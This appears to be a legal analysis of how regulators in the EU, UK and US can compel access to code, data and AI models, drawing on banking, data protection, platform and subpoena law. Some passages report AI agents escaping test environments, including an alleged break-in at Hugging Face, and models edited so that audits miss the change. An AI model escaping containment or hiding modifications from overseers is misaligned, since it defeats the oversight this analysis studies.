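Trading firms objected strongly because a strategy can lose its value once a rival learns it, and the code contains the whole strategy, including how the firm will react to events that haven't happened yet. Critics also doubted that the CFTC could protect such a valuable collection of code from hackers. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* describes compulsory registration and access to code as the plan's most serious flaws, although firms also complained that the plan's rules on risk controls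 were too prescriptive.

Others thought the plan was illegal. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, quotes CFTC commissioner Brian Quintenz as calling access to code without a subpoena a "likely unconstitutional, overreach". The obvious basis for that view is the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, but no court ever ruled on the plan.

The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Staff would have needed the commissioners' approval to demand code, but still not a subpoena. Firms had wanted a judge to review such demands, and the change did little to ease their concerns, according to JD Supra.

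Nothing more happened until June 2020, when the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the plan. The agency announced that it would not pursue proposals to make firms disclose source code "absent a subpoena". It instead proposed principles that would leave exchanges to write rules against disruption by electronic trading. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, questioned what the new principles would change.

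Regulation AT failed because of industry opposition and a new majority at the CFTC, so its failure doesn't prove that routine access to code is unlawful. The agency can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm. But a US proposal for similar access to AI models could meet the same resistance, because the firms that opposed Regulation AT had much in common with AI developers. Many held no licence, and their software was their most valuable asset.

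Article 92 of the EU AI Act expressly mentions source code and doesn't require a court order, so EU lawmakers have chosen the approach that the CFTC abandoned. But the Act limits this access more than the first version of Regulation AT would have. The Commission must adopt a reasoned request for a particular model, whereas CFTC staff could have opened any firm's archive.

### How closely does an AI developer resemble a bank?

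A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and the ECB can withdraw it. Most AI developers hold no licence. They must notify the Commission about their most advanced models, but they don't have to wait for permission to release them. A developer could therefore argue that it never accepted the kind of supervision that banks accept.

This argument is fairly weak in EU law. The judges in PNB Banka relied on legislation that places banks under "ongoing" supervision, not on the bank's consent, and lawmakers can also impose supervision on companies that need no licence. The AI Act already does so to some extent by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as their models are on the market.

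A developer would do better to compare banking law with the AI Act. Banking law provides for regular reviews and inspection programmes, and allows supervisors to station staff permanently at a bank. The General Court interpreted the word "necessary" in that context. The AI Act has no similar programme, and its Article 78 limits requests for data to what is "strictly necessary". The Act also gives developers a better argument for a hearing before an access decision, because Article 94 grants them procedural rights and doesn't expressly exclude investigatory measures.

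PNB Banka would help the Commission more if it wanted to evaluate a model for systemic risks than for compliance with the AI Act. For a compliance evaluation, the Act requires the Commission to try documents first, so it couldn't simply repeat the General Court's view that documents are no substitute for an inspection. For a systemic-risk evaluation, the Commission's position is much closer to the ECB's. It could argue that it is looking for danger rather than wrongdoing, and that a developer's offer of more documents doesn't let officials check whether the documents are accurate.

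If a developer called employee-level access an inspection, the Commission could use the same reasoning to answer that serious evidence is needed only for inspections that look for infringements. That answer would do little to justify searching employees' messages, because the AI Act does not give the Commission the express power that the ECB has to examine a company's records on its premises.

Financial supervision and AI regulation have broadly similar secrecy rules. According to the ECB guide, supervisors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave their jobs, and outside firms must sign confidentiality agreements. The EU treaties impose a similar duty on Commission officials, and Article 78 of the AI Act protects source code and trade secrets.

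A leaked credit model, however, would rarely endanger the public. It could help a competitor, but it would be of limited use without the bank's data. A leaked frontier model could endanger the public, and punishing the official who leaked the weights wouldn't get them back. Banking practice therefore gives the Commission better support for testing a model on the developer's servers than for taking a copy.

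## What have data protection and online platform regulators been allowed to see?

Data protection authorities can investigate AI developers, because a company that trains a model on text about people is processing personal data. Like bank supervisors, they don't have to suspect a breach before investigating. The EU Court of Justice has let public authorities request personal data in bulk, and it has ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must still show the disputed information to an authority or a court. Newer online platform laws expressly give regulators access to working algorithms, but no court appears to have ruled on a demand for that access.

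### What the GDPR lets authorities examine

Article 58(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives every national data protection authority the same investigative powers. An authority can demand any personal data a company holds and any other information it needs to do its job. It can also audit how the company handles data and, subject to EU and national procedural rules, enter its premises to examine its equipment. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

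These powers are broader than the AI Office's in two ways. A data protection authority can enter a developer's offices, which the AI Act doesn't let officials do. It can also question a company that processes data on the developer's behalf, such as a cloud provider, while information requests under the AI Act go only to the developer.

But the authority can use its Article 58 powers only for its own tasks, such as enforcing the GDPR and handling complaints. It could ask whether a developer had a lawful reason to train on patients' medical histories, and whether the model repeats them to strangers. Article 58 wouldn't let it investigate whether the model helps people make pathogens, because that has nothing to do with personal data.

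A data protection authority might still have grounds to examine the weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. If a model reveals someone's home address when prompted, an authority could argue that the weights contain personal data. The developer could reply that officials can check for this by querying the model on the developer's servers, without a copy of the weights.

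No data protection authority appears to have announced that it obtained a frontier model or a full set of training data. One reason may be that authorities can pressure companies in other ways. The GDPR requires companies to show that they comply, and an authority can order them to stop using data. In 2023 Italy's authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

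### SIA 'SS': bulk data with no end date

A Latvian tax case shows how the Court of Justice judges a demand for a large amount of personal data. SIA 'SS' ran a website where people advertised used cars. Sellers had to give details such as their name and telephone number, the price, and the car's chassis number, which can identify its owners. Barbey (2022), in *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*, recounts that the tax authority had access to this information until the company cut off that access and refused to restore it.

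The authority wanted either continuing access or a new set of data every month, with no end date. According to Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, it wanted to find out which of the site's customers might be breaking the rules, rather than pursue a particular tax evader.

In February 2022 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't prohibit such a request in principle, but that the tax authority must follow the GDPR's rules when making one. Those rules limit the purpose, the quantity and the period:

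- **Purpose:** The Latvian law required advertising sites to provide information at the tax authority's request, without saying why it might be needed in a particular case. When a law is this general, the request itself must state the specific purpose, so that the company and the courts can check whether it is lawful.
- **Quantity:** The authority can't collect personal data in a "general and indiscriminate" way if it doesn't need the data for that purpose.
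- **Period:** A request without an end date isn't automatically excessive, but collection must not last longer than is strictly necessary.

Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities?* (2022) explains that the tax authority has the burden of proving that it has limited both the amount of data and the period as far as possible. The Court of Justice left it to the Latvian court to decide whether the authority had done so.

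Mikiver and Siitam think the judgment may allow a very general law if the authority compensates by giving fuller reasons in its request. They criticise the Court for not making this clearer. They also point out that the Court didn't consider what the authority could do with the data afterwards, because the Latvian judges hadn't asked. They think screening large numbers of people for possible offenders requires a law with detailed limits.

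The ruling matters for public authorities' requests more widely, as Wahl notes in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (2022). It is particularly useful for interpreting the AI Act because, unlike the competition cases, it involved the "strictly necessary" limit that also appears in Article 78 of the Act. Under that limit, the tax authority had to justify how much data it collected but could still collect in bulk, so both a developer challenging the scope of a request and the Commission defending a broad one could cite the ruling.

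Suppose the AI Office demanded every conversation users had with a model last year, to see how often the model helped with cyberattacks. The developer could reasonably ask why a random sample wouldn't be enough. The Office might answer that such conversations are too rare to show up in a random sample, but it would need some evidence for that. The Office could also ask the developer to search the conversations and provide only the relevant ones.

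The Commission follows a separate data protection regulation with very similar principles. It probably wouldn't need a more detailed law to request personal data. As Mikiver and Siitam note, the General Court held in the Meta case that the Commission's general power to request information was a sufficient legal basis.

Eubelius warns that a company that answers an unlawful request could itself be liable, so a developer may even have to question a demand like this. But because the ruling protects the people whose data a company holds rather than the company's secrets, it would help a developer challenge demands for users' conversations much more than demands for weights or a log of training settings.

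### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: showing trade secrets to an authority

Three years later, a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract raised the question of what happens when the information is also a trade secret. An operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic behind her score. The company refused to say more than it already had, citing trade secrecy.

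An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The company had told CK little except that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, so she went to court again.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to her and a list of other scores for comparison. The court had good reason to want to check the company's account, because the information CK had received showed her credit standing as very good, although she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

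In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the applicant, CK, was entitled to an explanation she could understand. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The CJEU gave the data protection authority broader access than it gave CK. If a company believes that the information a person should receive contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't permit such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

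This makes it hard for an AI developer to argue that information is too secret for any official to see. The court noted that data protection officials have a duty of professional secrecy, and Commission officials have one too. The developer also can't withhold information just because it considers that information a trade secret.

The ruling doesn't establish that an authority can demand a whole model. The case was about CK's right to an explanation, and the authority would see the disputed information only to decide how much of it she could have. The judges didn't consider what an authority may demand for its own investigation, or whether it could keep a copy.

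### UK information notices

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can send a company an "information notice", a binding demand for information that the Commissioner "reasonably requires". The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and decide that the Commissioner should have used the power differently. An appeal normally suspends the notice, whereas a company that challenges a European Commission request in court normally has to answer it in the meantime.

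Two early appeals failed. The UK Independence Party challenged a notice about its use of data analytics in political campaigning, saying it was willing to cooperate. In 2018 the tribunal found the party's earlier answers inadequate and held that its stated willingness was not a good enough reason to cancel the notice. The General Court later took a similar view of PNB Banka's offer to send documents.

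In 2019 the tribunal dismissed an appeal from Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy that another regulator was investigating for possible crimes. The pharmacy feared that its answers might incriminate it, but the Act lets a company withhold some incriminating information, so there was no need to cancel the whole notice. Neither case concerned software or a trade secret, so they offer little guidance on a demand for an AI model.

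The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds three powers that could matter more for AI. The first makes clear that the Commissioner can demand documents as well as information. The second lets the Commissioner require a company to obtain and pay for a report from an approved expert, much as financial regulators can require one from a "skilled person". The third lets the Commissioner summon people, including former employees, for interview, but only if the Commissioner suspects a breach or an offence.

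The Commissioner could use an expert report to check, for example, a developer's claim that its model hasn't memorised personal data. No tribunal appears to have ruled on any of the three powers yet.

### Laws that expressly mention algorithms

The GDPR's list of investigative powers doesn't mention source code or algorithms, but two EU laws from 2022 do. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to reduce the risks their services create, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies, called gatekeepers, can use their power. The UK has since given similar powers to Ofcom, its online safety regulator, and to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

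| Power | What the regulator can demand | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 69 | During an inspection, access to and explanations of the company's IT systems and algorithms | No announced use against an algorithm |
| DSA, Article 72 | Access to databases and algorithms, explanations of them, and the preservation of documents | The Commission has ordered X to preserve documents |
| DMA, Article 21 | Access to any data and algorithms, information about testing, and explanations | No court ruling on access to an algorithm |
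| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Tests or demonstrations, and remote viewing of algorithms as they operate | Ofcom has fined companies over ordinary information requests, but no court has ruled on an algorithm test |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | A specified test or demonstration, or a temporary change in how a designated company operates | No court ruling on a compulsory test |

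Neither EU law defines "algorithm", and how much a regulator sees could depend on what the word means. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that selects posts for its users. It didn't publish the weights (the learned numbers) of the models that predict which posts a user will like. Someone reading the code could see that the system favours posts with a high predicted score, but not which posts would get one. A regulator could therefore argue that access to an algorithm must include the weights. The platform could answer that lawmakers would have mentioned weights if they had meant to include them. The Commission's 2026 regulation on AI evaluations avoids this dispute by listing weights separately.

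The UK powers rely more on testing. Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether a video app shows dieting videos to teenage girls. It could require the company to set up several test accounts with the age and viewing habits of a 14-year-old and report what the app recommends over two weeks. The CMA could require a company to change its ranking for a small group of users and measure the effect. In both cases the company runs the test on its own system, so the regulator gets new evidence without holding any code.

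This is close to the hosted testing that AI researchers describe. Lawmakers have now approved it for two sectors, so a developer would struggle to argue that compulsory tests on its own servers are unprecedented. But the regulator still has to trust the company to run the test properly, unless its officials can watch. The company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

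The first court to consider an EU demand for an algorithm would probably start with the competition cases, because the Commission enforces all these laws and Article 21 of the DMA uses the same phrase as the competition regulation, "all necessary information". The banking cases may be a better guide to Article 72 of the DSA, which lets the Commission monitor compliance without first suspecting a breach. Article 69 is a power of inspection, so a search of a platform's systems under it looks much more like a dawn raid, and judges could ask for serious evidence first. The platform would have less reason than an AI developer to dispute the legal basis, though, since the DSA expressly provides for inspections.

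### What the Commission asked X for

The best-known use of the DSA's technical powers concerns X's recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it added "three additional technical investigatory measures", according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*.

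First, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, due by 15 February. Second, according to eucrim, it ordered X to keep documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of 2025 or the end of the investigation, whichever came first. Third, it wanted access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces to study how X moderates content and how accounts go viral. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was also examining the prominence X gave to certain accounts.

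None of the three measures publicly required X to hand over the recommender system itself. The Commission asked for access to interfaces of a kind that X already sold to customers. It could learn which posts spread widely, but would have to rely on the documents to learn why. The second measure, the preservation order, was the most useful for an AI regulator to copy, because companies change their systems constantly and may not keep old records. An order to preserve training logs and earlier versions of a model would let officials decide later whether they needed to see them.

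X appears not to have challenged these demands in court. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, including by giving researchers poor access to public data, not for anything the Commission had found in the recommender system. *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to fix breaches behind the fine. X has challenged the fine in court, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. That case could clarify what a platform must disclose to researchers, but it doesn't directly test the Commission's power to examine an algorithm.

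In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender system breached the DSA because of its "rabbit hole effect", and told the company to change its feed (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). If TikTok contests a final decision, judges may have to examine how the Commission gathered its evidence. The Commission does not appear to have announced an equivalent finding about X's recommender system, nearly two years after it sent the demands.

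### Could the DSA reach a frontier model?

The investigation of X now includes an AI model. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, people used the chatbot Grok on X to make sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok and opened an investigation, which was still under way in early December.

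The DSA had already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. Her findings also show why a regulator may need more than a company's own reports, since officials who read only those three would not have known that the chatbot existed.

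If Vergnolle is right, the Commission could try to demand access to Grok's algorithms under Article 72 of the DSA, without relying on the AI Act. The same reasoning could apply to Google's Gemini models when they answer questions in Google Search, which the DSA also covers. A company that refused would risk a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and the Commission could add daily penalties for some refusals, such as refusing an inspection. The AI Act doesn't clearly allow daily penalties.

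The DSA would give the Commission only limited access, though, because the Commission would have to connect its demand to a risk that the platform creates, such as the spread of illegal images or harm to children. It could ask how Grok's filters work on X, and perhaps test the model without them to see how much they prevent. It would have a much weaker case for testing whether an unreleased version could escape its developer's control, because X's users would have no access to that version.

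## What could US authorities compel?

US authorities can force a developer to hand over existing safety records, but no federal statute clearly lets them order it to provide continuing access to a model for testing. The United States has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU AI Act. Federal agencies use general powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and they depend on voluntary agreements for access to models.

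### Federal Trade Commission subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It investigates with civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can require documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the FTC refuses, the company can still decline to comply until a federal judge orders it to.

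On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent these demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies have received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

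The FTC probably wants the marketing materials because its authority depends on a link to consumers. If a company told customers that its agents could not leave their test environment when its staff knew they could, that could be deception. Without such a link, the FTC would have little basis for asking how a model escaped.

A White House task force co-chaired by the head of the FTC has also announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi. No federal statute clearly imposes that duty, so the consequences for a developer that ignored it are uncertain.

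### Voluntary testing and export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

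Regulators can't use President Trump's executive order on government review of AI models to make a test compulsory. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* argues that participation could still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result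 a licensing system in practice.

Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreign customers. They don't give officials a general right to examine a model, but a department that can block exports of a company's best product can ask for access to it in return for approval. No court appears to have ruled on whether export law allows this.

### What California and New York officials can see

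California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. State officials see somewhat more than the public. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the removed material for five years.

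SB 53 doesn't let the Office test a model or read the logs behind a summary. It also defines incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to closely resemble California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law expressly entitles officials to a model's weights or a live model to test. The attorney general of either state could use general investigative powers to subpoena more records.

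A lawsuit might give state officials more access to a model than an investigation would. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, Curi reports. American rules on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, often let one side inspect and test the other's electronic material under a judge's supervision. The states' experts might therefore be able to test a version of the chatbot, but only to support the claims in the lawsuit.

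### The access terms of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make outside access compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pushing for the committee stage to begin in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of early December, the bill does not appear to have left committee.

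The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the biggest developers into two groups by their revenue and AI spending over three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| Who examines it | An independent auditor, every year | The same auditor, plus a verification organisation licensed by the government, which reports at least every six months |
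| What the examiner checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use of models |
| What the examiner can see | Records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same range of material, without redactions, for continuing assessment |
| What the developer can restrict | Note-taking, copying and removal of material, and where the review takes place | Only what reasonable, narrowly tailored protection of its secrets requires |

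Federal officials could demand a verifier's unredacted report and the materials supporting it. They could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding or follow up a serious incident, but they would not test the models themselves. A very large developer that refused its verifier access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's access clauses mention "systems" but not weights, while its section restricting state laws lists "model weights, training data, source code". A developer could argue that Congress would have listed weights in the access clauses if it had meant to include them. The verifier could reply that "all other information reasonably necessary" covers weights whenever the assessment requires them.

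The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill would remove much of the states' role by stopping them from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. An earlier draft limited its restrictions on states to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but those in the July bill have no end date.

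Federal agencies would also lose some informal leverage. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make that procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of such a risk. The Commerce Department could then no longer use export controls to block a model for that reason, so it would have less to offer in return for voluntary testing.

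### The subpoena test

Subpoenas are the main compulsory tool until Congress acts, and courts have made them easy to justify. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), a Labor Department official subpoenaed newspapers' records to find out whether federal wage law covered the newspapers and whether they had broken it. The newspapers called this an unconstitutional search. The Supreme Court held that a demand for records differs from a physical search, so the official did not need evidence of a violation. The inquiry only had to be lawful, the records relevant and the demand not excessive.

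Courts still judge agency demands for information by the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file detailed reports on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

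In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the tax authority did not have to show probable cause to suspect fraud when it sought to re-examine records from years it had already checked. The Court required the authority to have a legitimate purpose, ask for relevant information it did not already hold, and follow its own procedures. Judges may also refuse to enforce a summons issued to harass someone.

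Unlike the European Commission in a competition case, a US agency doesn't have to name a suspected infringement when it makes a demand. But American companies can usually wait for a judge to review the demand before they comply, which companies in the EU normally can't.

In *McLane v. EEOC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that appeals courts should normally defer to a trial judge's decision on whether to enforce an agency's subpoena. McLane, a distribution company, had fired a woman who failed a strength test when she returned from maternity leave. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, subpoenaed information including the names and contact details of other people who had taken the test. The trial judge refused to enforce that part of the subpoena, but the appeals court reconsidered the question from scratch and disagreed.

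That deference goes to the trial judge, not the agency, so a developer or an agency that loses before the judge has little chance on appeal unless the judge made a legal error. When the McLane case returned to the appeals court, the agency won again because the trial judge had applied too strict a definition of relevance.

### Searches and bulk data

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches matters more when officials want to carry out an inspection themselves. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector tried to enter the back area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court sided with him. But the Court also said inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting the business of a violation if they had chosen it under a neutral inspection plan.

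Authorities can sometimes inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police found stolen vehicles while inspecting a Brooklyn junkyard without one. The Supreme Court allowed the inspection because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, unannounced inspections were necessary, and the law limited when and what officers could inspect.

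The exception is narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, and the rule failed because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they complied. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of close supervision.

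In *Airbnb v. New York* (2019), a federal judge applied this reasoning to bulk data. A city law required home-rental platforms to hand over details of almost all their New York hosts every month so that officials could look for illegal rentals. The judge temporarily blocked the law, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The demand covered hosts whom nobody suspected of anything, it had no end date, and platforms had no real opportunity to contest it beforehand. The city could still issue subpoenas about particular rentals. The two sides settled in 2020, and Airbnb agreed to share a narrower set of data.

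A later case involved something closer to continuous monitoring. A federal rule required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry devices that reported their location around the clock. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce* (2023), a federal appeals court struck down the rule, holding that Congress had not authorised it and that the agency had not properly addressed the Fourth Amendment problem.

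### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use the company's pesticide safety research to assess competitors' products, and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking, but only for research Monsanto had submitted while federal law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had submitted later research knowing how the agency might use it, in return for permission to sell its products. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not block the agency.

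In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish the lists if it thought this might improve public health. The court reasoned that publication could destroy the value of secret recipes and that the state offered the companies nothing adequate in return.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court read *Monsanto* narrowly and said that selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit. A developer could therefore argue that officials can't make it surrender secrets in exchange for permission to sell its model.

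These cases mainly limit what the government may publish or give to competitors. They are much less help to a developer that wants to withhold a secret from an official who is legally bound to protect it. In an early test of the property argument against an AI law, a federal judge in California refused in March 2026 to suspend a state requirement to publish summaries of training data. xAI had challenged the requirement as both a taking of its trade secrets and compelled speech.

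### Compelled speech and retaliation

The First Amendment protects companies from having to express views they don't hold. A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

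A developer could cite this case if officials made it publish an opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. The argument would be weaker against a confidential request for test results. A result such as "the model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks" is a fact about a product, and courts allow governments much more freedom to require businesses to state facts.

Officials also may not use an investigation to punish someone for speaking. After Media Matters, a campaign group, reported that advertisements on X appeared beside extremist posts, the FTC demanded a wide range of the group's documents. In *Media Matters v. FTC* (2025), a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand as probable retaliation, partly because senior FTC officials had made hostile public comments about the group. An appeals court refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed.

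In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* (2026), the Supreme Court held that anti-abortion pregnancy centres could go to federal court to challenge a New Jersey subpoena for their donors' names, because the demand could discourage donors even before a judge enforced it. The ruling lets other organisations sue at this earlier stage if a demand might discourage their supporters, but it doesn't obviously extend to a demand for a developer's test results, which don't identify any supporters.

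Retaliation may be a more useful argument for Anthropic. The company warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the FTC's focus on its executives appears to confirm this. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked measures the Defense Department had taken against Anthropic, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public stance on military uses of AI. The next month, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

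### A subpoena for existing safety records

Suppose the FTC demands a developer's internal reports on every incident in the past two years in which an agent left its test environment. A court would probably enforce this demand. The FTC has authority to investigate whether the company misled customers about security, the reports could show whether it did, and the request clearly describes the records and the period.

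The constitutional arguments would do little to stop an FTC demand for a developer's existing reports. The developer can ask a judge to review the demand before it complies, an option the hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lacked. Federal law restricts what the FTC may disclose, so giving it a trade secret is not the same as publishing it. The compelled speech argument hardly applies because the developer did not write the reports at the government's command.

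A developer could still object to the burden, but courts generally ask whether compliance would seriously disrupt the company's normal business. A big developer would struggle to show that handing over a defined set of reports would do so, but a court might narrow a demand for every message that mentioned an agent.

Anthropic's most serious remaining argument is that the demand was retaliatory. That would depend on evidence of motive, and Anthropic could point to its earlier dispute with the Defense Department. The FTC could answer that it sent OpenAI a similar demand on the same day, and that both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models.

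A developer could more easily resist an FTC demand that had no connection to consumers. The FTC could ask for tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens if the developer had advertised the model as safe in that respect. Without such a claim, the developer could argue that the subject belongs to national security agencies, although the FTC might still call releasing a dangerous product "unfair".

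### An order to open a model for continuing tests

Now suppose the FTC orders the developer to give FTC staff an account on every new model so they can run their own tests each month. Officials have reason to want more than records. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited small models of the kind used in lending to reverse chosen decisions, and found that documents and black-box tests would not reveal the edits.

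An order to let regulators run experiments on a company's systems month after month would probably need a new statute. The FTC can demand documents, physical items, answers and testimony, but its investigative powers don't expressly include ongoing experiments. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute authorises instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. They could also see ongoing testing as supervision rather than investigation. Congress has expressly allowed regular examinations of banks, but the futures regulator dropped its plan for routine access to trading firms' code amid similar doubts about its legality.

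The developer could also object under the Fourth Amendment because the demand, as in the Airbnb case, would have no end date and would not depend on suspicion. An account that let officials browse internal systems would also resemble the inspection in *Barlow's* more than a request for papers. A statute could reduce both problems by defining what officials may test and how often, and by letting the developer take objections to a judge before complying.

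There is a serious argument that existing law already lets the FTC compel model testing. The agency's procedural rules let it demand electronic media for testing as well as copying, and *Morton Salt* shows that an agency can make companies prepare new reports. The FTC could therefore try to make a developer run a set of prompts and send back the results, which would not require the agency to log in to the developer's systems.

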